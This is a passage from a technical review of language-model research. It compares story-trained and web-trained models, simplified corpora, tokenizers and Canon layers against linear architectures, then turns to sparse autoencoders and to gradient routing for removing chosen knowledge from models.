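| 165 million | 20.6 | 33.9 | 29.0 |

Taking logarithms converts these figures to losses, so the effect of each factor can be measured as a difference in loss. On the same simplified test text, going from 1 to 165 million parameters lowers the loss by 1.50 nats for models trained on simplified text and by 1.57 nats for models trained on ordinary text. Training on simplified instead of ordinary text lowers it by 0.57 nats in the smallest model and 0.50 nats in the largest. In this experiment, neither effect depends much on the other, and the increase in size lowers the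 loss about three times as much as the change of text.

Lower loss on familiar text does not necessarily mean greater ability. Zero-shot tests, in which the model gets no examples or further training, are a better check. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the unrestricted versions of BLiMP, ARC-Easy and PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks.

| Test (chance) | 1 million, simplified | 1 million, ordinary | 165 million, simplified | 165 million, ordinary |
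|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (50) | 62.2 | 59.6 | 77.4 | 77.1 |
| PIQA (50) | 53.4 | 53.3 | 64.2 | 59.6 |
| ARC-Easy (25) | 26.5 | 27.5 | 33.0 | 37.0 |

The larger models score 15 to 18 points higher on grammar, while the choice of training text changes scores by less than 3 points. On ARC-Easy, the larger model scores 4 points lower when trained on the simplified corpus. But when Muckatira and colleagues kept only questions written in simple words, the model trained on simplified text scored higher, 39.8% to 37.2%. The deficit on the full test therefore seems to come largely from scientific vocabulary that was rare or absent in the simplified corpus.

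The filter also changed where the text came from. Books make up 51% of the simplified corpus and 4% of the ordinary one. The advantage on PIQA could come from the books rather than the simpler words.

The paper's best-known claim is that a 165-million-parameter model can match one six times its size if the language is simple enough. The small model, trained on 22 billion simplified tokens, averaged 64% on simple-word versions of eight tests, against 62% for Pythia-1B. This lead depends on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the small model scored 79% and Pythia-1B scored 50%. Without RTE, Pythia-1B leads by 63% to 62%. The simple-word version of RTE may have had only 14 questions, since all eight models' scores on it are multiples of one-fourteenth, to within rounding. On the unrestricted tests, the small model averaged 56%, slightly below Pythia-160M at 57%.

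Simpler text also did not help the model learn from examples in its prompt. On seven of the tests, its average score fell from 62% with no examples to 54% with four. Pythia-1B barely improved, going from 59% to 60%, so this ability may require a larger model than any in the study.

### The same content in plainer language

Filtering removes whole subjects along with their vocabulary. *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (Velasco and Roque, 2025) avoided this by having Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each paragraph with simpler words and shorter sentences. The original text was 2 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. Velasco and Roque dropped a paragraph from both versions if the model had changed its length too much, so the two corpora cover the same content. The simplified version has 1.71 billion tokens and about half as many different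 words as the original.

The models trained on each version had 28 to 500 million parameters, excluding embeddings. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the original text and the second is for the simplified text.

| Test | 28 million | 79 million | 256 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven language tasks, after further training | 67.4 / 67.1 | 68.9 / 68.8 | 69.8 / 70.3 | 71.2 / 70.8 |
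| BLiMP | 67.8 / 66.9 | 70.7 / 70.4 | 72.4 / 72.5 | 72.2 / 72.6 |
| Entity tracking | 16.2 / 18.8 | 28.9 / 20.7 | 29.7 / 22.6 | 20.8 / 22.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 33.3 / 31.9 | 38.8 / 38.1 | 42.1 / 38.8 | 41.0 / 34.0 |

Simplifying the language made almost no difference to the models' grammar scores or to their performance after training on each task. Across all six sizes, models trained on the two corpora differed by at most 0.8 points on the seven tasks and about 1 point on BLiMP. Increasing model size from 28 million to 500 million parameters added about 4 points on the seven tasks and 4 to 6 on BLiMP.

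Models trained on the original text were often better at ARC-Easy and at entity tracking, which tests whether a model can follow what happens to objects, but these results are noisier. The original-text model's entity-tracking score falls from 29.7% at 256 million parameters to 20.8% at 500 million, which is close to chance. Velasco and Roque suspect that 2 billion tokens were too few for the largest models. They used only one seed for pre-training, so a difference of a few points could be random variation.

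They report that small models fall further behind large ones on the original text than on the simplified text. They measure the gap as a difference in perplexity, which exaggerates the effect on harder text. A rise in perplexity from 20 to 30 is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 15, although both add 0.41 nats to the loss. Small size is still a greater handicap on harder text when the gap is measured in nats, at least in the figures from Muckatira and colleagues. With each model tested on its own kind of text, the smallest was 1.90 nats behind the largest on ordinary text and 1.50 behind on simplified text.

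Both studies help explain why TinyStories is a poor source of grammar. In experiments by Paraskeva and colleagues, models trained on TinyStories scored about 10 points lower on BLiMP than models trained on equal amounts of the more varied BabyLM text. Restricting web text to a child's vocabulary caused no such loss, and neither did having a language model rewrite it in plain sentences. The weakness therefore probably comes from the stories' limited range of content and sentence types, rather than their simple words or machine authorship.

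### The tokenizer as a third factor

Story-trained and web-trained models also often use different tokenizers. Finke and colleagues tested how much this matters by training their largest SimpleStories model with two tokenizers. One was GPT-2's, which has 50,257 tokens and was designed for web text. The other had 4,096 tokens and was built from the stories, starting with common English word parts such as "un", "re", "ed" and "ing".

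A GPT-based judge gave 200 stories from each model scores out of 100. The custom tokenizer raised average scores by 26.7 points for coherence and 27.5 for overall quality. The model that used it had 35 million parameters instead of 65 million because its embedding table was smaller, so extra capacity cannot explain the gain.

Finke and colleagues credit both the smaller vocabulary and the tokenizer's attention to word parts. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't show which mattered more. Training a third model with an ordinary 4,096-token tokenizer would separate the two effects. A large vocabulary might hurt a story-trained model because many of the tokens are rare or absent in the stories, so the model has little chance to learn them.

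A difference in vocabulary size complicates Eldan and Li's comparison of GPT-2 small with a story-trained model of the same depth and width. Some of the story-trained model's lead in grammar may come from its smaller vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. The size of this effect is unknown, because GPT-2's tokenizer suits the web text GPT-2 learned from much better than it suits children's stories.

The effect may be smaller at web scale, where embeddings make up a tiny share of the parameters and even rare tokens appear many times in training, but an experiment on a 35-million-parameter story model cannot establish whether it is.

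### Filling in the four cells

The table combines these results with earlier ones from Paraskeva and colleagues and from Nguyen's n-gram study. Nguyen trained models on Wikipedia, which is narrower than the web but much broader than TinyStories.

| | Simple stories | Broad text |
|---|---|---|
| **Tiny model (up to 165 million parameters)** | BLiMP: 61–63%. Loss on stories: 1.43 nats | BLiMP: 75–77% for the two largest. Loss on Wikipedia: 2.63 nats |
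| **Larger model (1 to 1.4 billion)** | BLiMP: empty. Loss on stories: 1.22 nats | BLiMP: 84%. Loss on Wikipedia: 2.26 nats |
| **Web-scale model** | Empty | Many results, but no matched story-trained model |

The most important missing result is a large story-trained model's score on any test of ability. Matched comparisons of features and circuits are also missing, even between a tiny story-trained model and a tiny web-trained one.

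Loss is the only measure with a result in all four cells of the upper two rows. Increasing model size from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowers loss by 0.21 nats on stories and 0.37 on Wikipedia. Switching from Wikipedia to stories lowers it by 1.20 nats at the smaller size and 1.04 at the larger. The choice of text accounts for most of the difference in loss, but this is weak evidence about ability, because each model was tested on its own kind of text and Wikipedia is harder to predict.

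### How much each factor explains

For grammar, it is possible to make a rough estimate by moving from a tiny story-trained model to Pythia-1B in steps:

| Change | BLiMP score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| From stories to ordinary web text, at 91 to 98 million parameters | 62 → 75 | 13 |
| From 98 to 165 million parameters | 75 → 77 | 2 |
| From 2.1 billion to about 300 billion training tokens, at about 160 million parameters | 77 → 80 | 3 |
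| From 160 million to 1 billion parameters | 80 → 84 | 4 |

Of the 22-point grammar gap, about 13 points come from the change of text, 6 from model size and 3 from further training. But the change of text also came with an increase from 160 million to 2.1 billion tokens. With equal numbers of tokens, Paraskeva and colleagues found a gap of about 10 points, although their comparison corpus was not ordinary web text. Narrow data therefore explains roughly half of the 22-point gap, perhaps somewhat more. This estimate is approximate because the scores come from separate studies with different tokenizers and training settings.

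The shares of the gap attributed to size and data also depend on which is changed first. In Paraskeva and colleagues' experiments, extra size barely helped the story-trained models. If that continued up to a billion parameters, increasing the size first would close almost none of the gap, and then changing the text would close nearly all of it.

Knowledge depends more on model size and the amount of training text. On ARC-Easy, the 165-million-parameter model trained on 2.1 billion ordinary tokens scored 37%, Pythia-160M scored 44% and Pythia-1B scored 57%. More training text accounts for about 7 points and greater size for about 13. These studies did not test a story-trained model on ARC-Easy, so the effect of narrow data is unknown. It is probably large, since stories for toddlers contain very little science.

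Either a narrower corpus or a larger model can be enough to produce coherent writing. Tiny models write coherently when trained on stories but not when trained on FineWeb, and large models write coherently when trained on web text. Simplifying the vocabulary has a smaller effect. Muckatira and colleagues had GPT-4 grade continuations of simple story openings, and their 165-million-parameter model, trained on simplified text, did about as well on grammar and creativity as Pythia-410M. For this task, simplifying the text therefore helped about as much as making the model 2.5 times larger.

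Rankings of training corpora mostly stay the same when model size changes, if the corpora are broad and the training settings are suitable. Separate evidence is needed to show whether this also holds for rankings of architectures.

A large model trained on stories would improve these estimates more than another tiny one. Training one is feasible, since Nguyen's run used 1.4 billion parameters. Testing such a model on BLiMP would show whether greater size can improve grammar when the training text remains narrow.

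## Do architectures that win on small synthetic tasks win in large web runs?

Rankings of training corpora mostly stay the same when model size changes, but developers also have to choose an architecture, the design of the network. A single large trial of a new design can cost about $100,000, so a small test that picked the right design would save a lot of money. The most direct evidence on whether small tests can do this comes from two papers by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, who ran the experiments at Meta. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) compares designs in small models, mostly below 100 million parameters, trained on artificial tasks. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tests the predictions from those comparisons on web text, in 64 training runs of models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. The results were public by December 2025, and Allen-Zhu wrote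 the paper later.

### Training on one skill at a time

A story exercises grammar, memory and everyday knowledge all at once. A synthetic skill task is artificial training data built to exercise and measure one ability. Allen-Zhu designed five:

| Task | Ability | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Reasoning depth | Follow a chain of links for a given number of steps |
| Brevo | Reasoning breadth | List everything an item depends on, in a valid order |
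| Capo | Knowledge capacity | Memorise invented biographies after 100 exposures to each |
| Mano | Using stored knowledge | Work out nested sums whose results wrap around at 23 |
| Lano | Hierarchical structure | Write sequences that obey a hidden grammar |

In a small Depo problem, the model reads the pairs "b c", "a d", "c a" and "d b". Each pair means that the second item follows the first. The model must then name the item three steps after "a". The chain runs from "a" to "d", then "b", then "c", so the answer is "c". The model must answer immediately, without first writing down "d" and "b". The real problems have up to 375 items and 8 steps, or up to 125 items and 16 steps in a version where each name is five to seven tokens long.

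A program generates new problems throughout training, mixing short and long chains, so a model can master one-step questions before moving on to those with two or more steps. Under the published settings, a Depo run covers about 23 to 39 billion tokens, at least 49 times the size of TinyStories. Allen-Zhu tested each design at four sizes and three levels of difficulty and kept the best result from several learning rates. Capo was the exception, with models of up to 500 million parameters.

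### The Canon layer

These tasks led Allen-Zhu to the Canon layer, a small addition that mixes information between neighbouring tokens. If $h_t$ is the list of numbers that represents token $t$, the layer replaces it with

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{k=0}^{3} w_k \odot h_{t-k}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of tokens back from the current one, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the model learns the four lists of weights $w_k$ during training. If every entry of $w_1$ were 0.5 and the other weights were zero, each number would gain half the value it has at the previous token.

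A Canon layer can replace the previous-token head in an induction circuit because it passes information from each token directly to the next. In a copying test with 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed a width of at least 128, but a width of 16 was enough with Canon layers. The layer can go before attention (position A), inside attention (B), before the feed-forward network (C) or inside it (D). Using all four positions adds at most 0.15% to the parameter count of the models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters.

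Canon layers produced large gains in the small experiments. On Depo problems with up to eight steps, an ordinary transformer scored close to zero even at four steps, while one with Canon layers scored above 50% at eight. Allen-Zhu estimates that the layers increase reasoning depth two- to fourfold, reasoning breadth by 30% and knowledge capacity by 10 to 15%.

Saving one layer of attention cannot explain such a large gain in depth. Allen-Zhu attributes the gain to faster progress from easy problems to hard ones, because Canon layers give the training signal a direct route to earlier tokens at every layer. Two results support this. Canon layers in the first block alone recovered only a small part of the gain, and in some runs the layers made no difference on one-step questions but a large difference on longer chains. The claim is only about learning speed, since an ordinary transformer might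 reach the same accuracy with much more training.

### Simple and elaborate memories

Allen-Zhu also compared transformers with linear models, which replace attention with a memory of fixed size. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so its cost per token grows with the length of the text, while a linear model's stays the same. The memory is a matrix $S$ that stores values $v$ under keys $k$. Gated linear attention, the simplest of the designs, lets old contents fade and adds the new pair:

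$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t) + v_t k_t^{\top}.$$

Gated DeltaNet first looks up what the memory already holds under the key, and then writes only a correction:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}.$$

Suppose a key of length 1 already has the value 5, the stored value has not decayed, and the same key arrives with the value 8. Gated linear attention then returns 13 for that key. Gated DeltaNet returns about 8 if $\beta_t$ is close to 1, so it can overwrite an old fact.

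On the small tasks, this extra machinery mattered much less once every model had Canon layers. Gated linear attention, which had been the weakest design, then roughly matched Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2, another elaborate linear model. Allen-Zhu concluded that much of what the elaborate designs add is local mixing, which a Canon layer supplies with less overhead.

### The test on web text

Allen-Zhu first looked for these differences in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, a common scale in academic research, but most of the differences disappeared. Changing only the random seed moved scores by up to 4 points on one standard test and 9 on a retrieval test, more than most of the gaps between architectures.

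The large-scale study used at least ten times as many tokens and a better corpus, Nemotron-CC, which is filtered web text partly rewritten by a language model. Sixteen runs compared a standard Llama-type transformer with one that has Canon layers, and the other 48 covered the three linear designs. Allen-Zhu trained each model at two or three learning rates instead of repeating it with different seeds. The table gives the transformer's scores without and with Canon layers, both averaged over 13 standard tests and on one of those tests, MMLU, which covers a broad range of knowledge and problem solving.

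| Parameters, training tokens | Average of 13 tests | MMLU | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25.5% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 36.7% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32.0% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 27.7% |

The last column shows how much earlier the model with Canon layers first reached the standard model's final MMLU score. At 8 billion parameters, it took about 723 billion tokens instead of a trillion. MMLU scores jump by 2 or 3 points between checkpoints, so the model could have reached that score early by chance, but smoothing the curve still gave a saving of 25.5 to 28.1%. The estimate for the smallest model is much less stable. In a simple implementation, Canon layers make each training step about 13% slower, which reduces the 30% saving in tokens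 to roughly 20% in time. A later implementation made each step only 2 to 3% slower.

In all four settings, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them on the 13-test average. But the Canon models also used a reduced form of position encoding, the signal that gives attention each token's position, so the gain is the combined effect of both changes.

The linear models produced this pattern on the 13-test average, again without and with Canon layers:

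| Parameters | Gated linear attention | Gated DeltaNet | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 56.9 → 59.7 | 58.0 → 59.4 | 58.1 → 58.1 |
| 3 billion | 63.0 → 64.2 | 63.7 → 64.2 | 62.4 → 63.6 |
| 8 billion | 67.6 → 68.0 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 67.3 → 67.2 |

Gated linear attention catches up with Gated DeltaNet at every size, and their training losses are nearly the same. On MMLU, Gated DeltaNet still leads at 8 billion parameters, but its lead shrinks from 1.8 points to 1.0. Canon layers also help gated linear attention less as models grow, saving 62% of tokens at 1.3 billion parameters, 40% at 3 billion and 24% at 8 billion.

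### Predictions and outcomes

Allen-Zhu lists seven findings from the small tasks next to what happened on web text:

| Finding on small tasks | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Yes |
| With Canon layers, reduced position encoding helps on longer texts | Yes | Yes, for the two changes together |
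| Canon layers help gated linear attention most, then Gated DeltaNet, then Mamba2 | Not visible | Yes, in almost every case |
| With Canon layers, gated linear attention matches Gated DeltaNet and beats Mamba2 | Partly, within noise | Yes |
| A smaller output gate improves two linear designs | Not visible | Yes, but in unpublished runs |
| Linear models are poor at retrieving facts from a text | Yes, less clearly | Yes |
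| Linear models learn multi-step reasoning more slowly | All models fail | Almost all models fail |

The finding about retrieval held up well. Allen-Zhu gave each model the birth years of five people, mixed with unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, transformers answered correctly at least 99.5% of the time and linear models between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, both transformers with 8 billion parameters stayed above 97%, while the best linear model of that size scored 68%, a weakness that did not show up on the standard tests.

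The order of benefits in the third row is less certain than "almost every case" suggests. At 3 billion parameters, Mamba2 gained more than Gated DeltaNet on both the 13-test average and MMLU. The small-scale study also says Gated DeltaNet benefits least among the linear designs, whereas on web text Mamba2 benefited least. The same study states that adding Canon layers to linear models never hurts, but at 1.3 billion parameters Mamba2 scored 43.1 on MMLU with them and 45.4 without, and its score was 2 to 3 points lower with them throughout the second half of training. Allen-Zhu compared output gates on small tasks and in larger runs but published neither set of results.

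Multi-step reasoning could not be tested properly, because most models scored near chance even on a very simple two-step question. The prompt gave three people's birth years, then three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and the model had to give Bob's year without any working. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%, and every model scored within 5 points of that except the transformers with 8 billion parameters, which reached about 50% when the prompt contained no other text. That exception fits the prediction, but it mostly disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

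Allen-Zhu argues from this that small tasks are better for comparing designs, since they reveal differences in skills that even a compute-heavy web run barely teaches. This is a fair criticism of the web runs, but it does not confirm the prediction, because an advantage that appears only on ideal training data might never matter on web text. Larger models may well learn the two-step task, and comparing designs at that scale would settle the question, but it would take much more compute.

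### How strong is the evidence?

Allen-Zhu alone designed the tasks, the layer and the retrieval tests, and ran all the experiments, so the tasks may favour the layer. For example, the Depo version with names of five to seven tokens directly rewards a model for joining neighbouring tokens. But most of the tests on web text are standard ones written by others, and the gains do not come from a weak baseline. The standard 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points higher on ten shared tests than a similar model that Nvidia trained on the same data for the same number of tokens.

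A prediction is stronger evidence if it comes before the result. The claim that Canon layers improve transformers appeared in May 2025, and the large transformer models followed in July. The small-scale results for Gated DeltaNet appeared in a later version of the paper, which already cites the large runs. Its match with gated linear attention therefore shows agreement between the two scales, but may not have been predicted in advance.

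The large runs also left out designs that did badly on the small tasks, such as ALiBi, another way of handling position. To show that a small test ranks designs correctly, a researcher would have to scale up some of the designs that did badly on it and find that they still do badly. The sizes of the gains did not carry over. A layer that doubled or quadrupled reasoning depth on Depo added about one point to the average of 13 tests.

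### Tests by other groups

Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers*, tested a layer like Canon at position B only. Their models learned from web text:

| Parameters, training tokens | Perplexity without → with | Average accuracy on 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion, 15 billion | 19.12 → 18.66 | 47.3% → 46.9% |
| 1.8 billion, 100 billion | 11.71 → 11.50 | 58.4% → 58.9% |
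| 7 billion (1 billion active), 100 billion | 9.86 → 9.74 | 62.5% → 63.0% |

The layer lowered the loss slightly every time, by 0.024, 0.018 and 0.012 nats. In the largest model, however, the average score on a set of retrieval tests fell from 48.2% to 47.3%. The benefit almost disappeared when the 0.3-billion-parameter model used QK-norm, a common technique that rescales the numbers attention compares. Allen-Zhu's transformers with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters used QK-norm and still gained from Canon layers at all four positions, so using all four may help with QK-norm even if using one barely does.

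Sieberling and colleagues also tested their own design on both small tasks and web text. A Canon layer uses the same weights at every position, but in their dynamic version the weights depend on the current token, so a model can treat "the old can" differently before "opener" and before "swim". On six small synthetic tasks, the average score was 0.71 for a plain transformer, 0.79 with fixed weights and 0.82 with dynamic ones. The best dynamic version also had lower perplexity than fixed weights in all three web models. Allen-Zhu had not pursued dynamic weights because it was unclear whether their benefits would outweigh their drawbacks.

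Other developers have reached similar conclusions about local mixing. *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a blog post about Mamba2's successor, explains that the new model can drop its separate short convolution, a layer much like Canon, because its memory update performs one implicitly. This supports Allen-Zhu's view that elaborate memories partly do local mixing. *Flipping the Script*, by mlechner, describes LFM2, which keeps the short convolutions and drops linear attention instead. According to Allen-Zhu, two far larger open models, Inkling with 975 billion parameters and Marin with 535 billion, also use short convolutions at some of the Canon positions. Their developers found the idea worth using at that size, but only a matched run without the convolutions could measure the benefit.

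### An earlier benchmark for architectures

The six tasks in the dynamic-weights experiment come from *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024). They include recalling a value that appeared earlier next to a given key, copying selected tokens while ignoring noise, and compressing a sequence into a single token. Poli and colleagues first trained 21 two-block designs on these tasks, which takes minutes. They then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on the Pile, a broad text collection.

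Among successive versions of Hyena, a design built on long convolutions, those that scored higher on the small tasks had lower perplexity on the Pile. This relationship was noisier across different families of design. Hybrids that alternate attention with other kinds of layer did best on both the small tasks and the Pile. Scores on the memorisation task hardly varied between designs and did not predict performance on the Pile.

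The ranking also depended on how the models split text. When they read single bytes instead of word pieces, the transformer went from competitive to worst at every computing budget. A small test that predicts the ranking for one way of splitting text can therefore fail to predict it for another. As in Allen-Zhu's work, the same people designed the tasks and the winning architectures. The main comparison used about $2 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations per model. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one of Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter runs used about 2,400 times as many.

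Researchers still rely on the benchmark. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) uses three of its tasks to evaluate new linear designs, on the grounds that results on these tasks predict how architectures rank at large scale.

### Gains that shrink with size

An advantage found in small models can persist in larger ones but become too small to matter. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that starting training with smaller random weights than usual lowered the loss by about 0.05 nats at 0.1 billion parameters but by only 0.003 at 1.5 billion. The paper attributes the decline to two parts of the architecture that suppress the effect, and changing them restored the gain. A small-scale gain may therefore fade because of something else in the larger model that a developer can fix. Allen-Zhu cites a similar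 decline, found by Wen and colleagues, for new optimizers, the procedures that update a model's parameters. Claimed savings of 29 to 50% shrank as models grew, to at most 9% against well-tuned baselines at 1.2 billion parameters.

One small project, Forgather's *Custom Canon (Canon-A + NoPE + QK-Norm)*, tried to choose an architecture using TinyStories itself. A standard transformer with 4 million parameters reached a loss of 1.301 on the stories. A Canon layer at position A lowered this to 1.264, and one at position B lowered it to 1.215. Canon layers therefore also help models trained on stories, as they do on the skill tasks and in the web runs.

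The project then built a model with about 162 million parameters that had a Canon layer at position A, QK-norm and no position encoding. On the stories, the version without position encoding had been 11% faster than the standard model, with a loss only 0.011 higher. At the larger size it was slower than the standard models, and its loss of 2.678 was the worst in its group, 0.06 above that of one of those models. This is weak evidence of a failed transfer, because the learning rate suited the standard design, the software for the Canon layer had not been adapted to larger models, and the documentation does not name the larger model's training text.

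Ranking architectures by their loss on stories is riskier than ranking them on skill tasks, because a good average loss can hide a missing ability. In Allen-Zhu's runs at 8 billion parameters, every linear model had a lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than the standard transformer, but all of them were worse at retrieving a birth year from 500 tokens of other text. The average TinyStories story is about 220 tokens long, so training on these stories does little to teach retrieval over that distance. Local mixing, by contrast, helps in almost any text. A small experiment could test where stories are a reliable guide by training the same four designs on TinyStories, with and without Canon layers, and comparing their order with the published order on web text.

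## Do research methods developed on story-trained models work on larger ones?

A research method developed on a story-trained model can work on a larger model even when the findings from the smaller one do not hold there. Suppose a researcher finds a feature for lost toys in a story-trained model, then applies the same procedure to a web-scale model and finds features for legal citations. The procedure works on both models, but nobody has tested whether the larger one has a feature for lost toys.

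### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, became prominent through work on models trained on broad text. In 2023, Anthropic researchers fitted them to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, trained on the Pile, and focused on an autoencoder with 4,096 features. In 2024, they applied the method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using autoencoders with up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers fixed its activation at a high value, the model described itself as the bridge. These results suggest that the method works on larger models, but they don't test whether methods transfer from story-trained models.

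Readable features do not show how much of the model an autoencoder has captured. A stricter test replaces a layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) expresses the result as "pretraining compute recovered", the share of its training the original model had completed when it predicted text equally well. The paper cites a figure of 10% for GPT-4 with a single layer reconstructed by an autoencoder with 16 million features.

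Many studies instead report the share of loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss with the activity deleted altogether. This measure can make the same result look much better. In a small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, the original loss was 2.71 nats, and one reconstruction with a loss of 3.02 recovered 8% of the compute. If deleting the activity had raised the loss to 6.0, the share of loss recovered would be $2.98/3.29$, or 91%. The two figures differ so much because loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so the last few tenths of a nat take most of the compute.

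Bushnaq had already pointed out this logarithmic effect in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread of informal posts. One commenter agreed that the damage is real and easy to overlook, but suggested judging autoencoders by their usefulness on practical tasks. Results on such tasks have been mixed. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple classifiers using a model's raw activity detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on autoencoder features. The team then made autoencoder research a lower priority.

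By 2026, researchers had shown that autoencoders find readable features in models of every size they tried, but not that these features form a complete or unique set. Ghosh and colleagues found that two autoencoders fitted to the same model can differ in most of their features. Bushnaq and colleagues say that autoencoders and related methods have significantly advanced our understanding of what models represent, but that none has yet described a model's computation with fully satisfactory accuracy.

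### Gradient routing on stories

Gradient routing confines chosen knowledge to chosen parameters during training, so that developers can delete it later. Filtering the training data is the simplest way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, but filters miss some of the relevant text. Gradient routing is meant to work even when many examples are unlabeled. Some of its first tests on language models used stories, unlike those of sparse autoencoders.

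In a simplified form, each training step changes parameter $\theta_j$ by

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_j},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L(x)$ is the loss on text $x$, and $m_j(x)$ is a switch. In ordinary training, every switch is 1. When the text contains knowledge to be removed, the switches are 0 for all parameters outside a designated group, so only that group learns from it. After training, the developer sets the group to zero.

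Three studies tested versions of this idea first on stories and then on natural text: *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Models trained on stories | Models trained on natural text | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
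| Cloud and colleagues | 28 million parameters | 0.7 billion, educational web pages | Higher loss on text the model should still know |
| Shilov and colleagues | 8 to 64 million, English and Spanish | 254 million, Wikipedia | 5 to 6% of training compute |
| Roland and colleagues | 26 million | 50 million to 5 billion, web pages, papers and code | Up to 10% more active feed-forward parameters |

In the first study, Cloud and colleagues tried to remove what a model learned from stories containing "forest", "tree", "woodland" or their plurals. These stories made up a fifth of the corpus. The researchers added neurons to some layers, directed learning from selected words in the stories to the new neurons, and deleted those neurons after training. They then measured how much the loss on forest stories rose, and how much of the rise remained after retraining on 64 such stories.

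When every forest story was labelled, filtering was the most robust method. Gradient routing removed more knowledge of forests than filtering did when some labels were missing. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption: once the designated neurons have learned about forests from labelled stories, they also help predict unlabelled forest stories, which leaves less for the rest of the model to learn. But gradient routing also raised the loss on other stories, in proportion to the amount of text routed, and its results were sensitive to the settings.

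### Gradient routing on natural text

Cloud and colleagues then trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model on web pages, routing 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". After deleting the designated neurons, they repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general web text, then tried to restore its knowledge by retraining it on two virology examples. The losses in nats were:

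| Test text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| General web pages | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

The method worked on the larger model, but it needed the repair as well as the deletion. Deletion alone damaged general prediction even more than prediction of virology text. After the repair, the damage was concentrated on virology, at 0.18 nats compared with 0.03 for general text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the virology test barely changed the result, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

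Shilov and colleagues attributed part of the damage to the first method's blocking of the training signal at the neurons' outputs. This also changed the updates to other parameters and still let some information through. Their version blocks the parameter updates directly, as in the formula above. They tested it by removing Spanish from models trained on TinyStories in English and Spanish.

Leakage of Spanish into the rest of the model is the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss on Spanish, divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens in the training data. In one run, the 64-million-parameter model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. For data filtering, leakage would be 100% by definition, because an ordinary model learns fully from every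 example the filter misses.

Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but the larger models also trained on more text, and the designated group stayed the same size, so it made up a smaller share of the larger models. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English, since many of its words occur only in Spanish text.

Biology is harder to separate from the rest of Wikipedia because articles on medicine and chemistry also contain some of it. In the 254-million-parameter model, gradient routing raised the loss on biology more than filtering out biology articles did, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model on biology until it matched a model with nothing removed. A model that had unlearned biology after training needed 50 steps, the two filtered models needed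 325 and 350, and the gradient-routed model needed 350. The gradient-routed model started with slightly worse general predictions, which may have slowed relearning. After adjusting for this, its later progress matched that of the model filtered only for biology.

Roland and colleagues tested a design with a separate removable module for each kind of knowledge, so that one training run can produce several versions of a model. They measured success by a compute ratio, similar to pretraining compute recovered. A ratio of 0.6 on a topic means the model predicts text on it as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. On SimpleStories, they gave four of the 48 topics their own modules. With the "alien encounters" module active, the model scored 0.99 on that topic. With the module for "a deadline or time limit" removed, the model still scored 0.61 on that topic, compared with 0.65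 for a model trained on filtered data.

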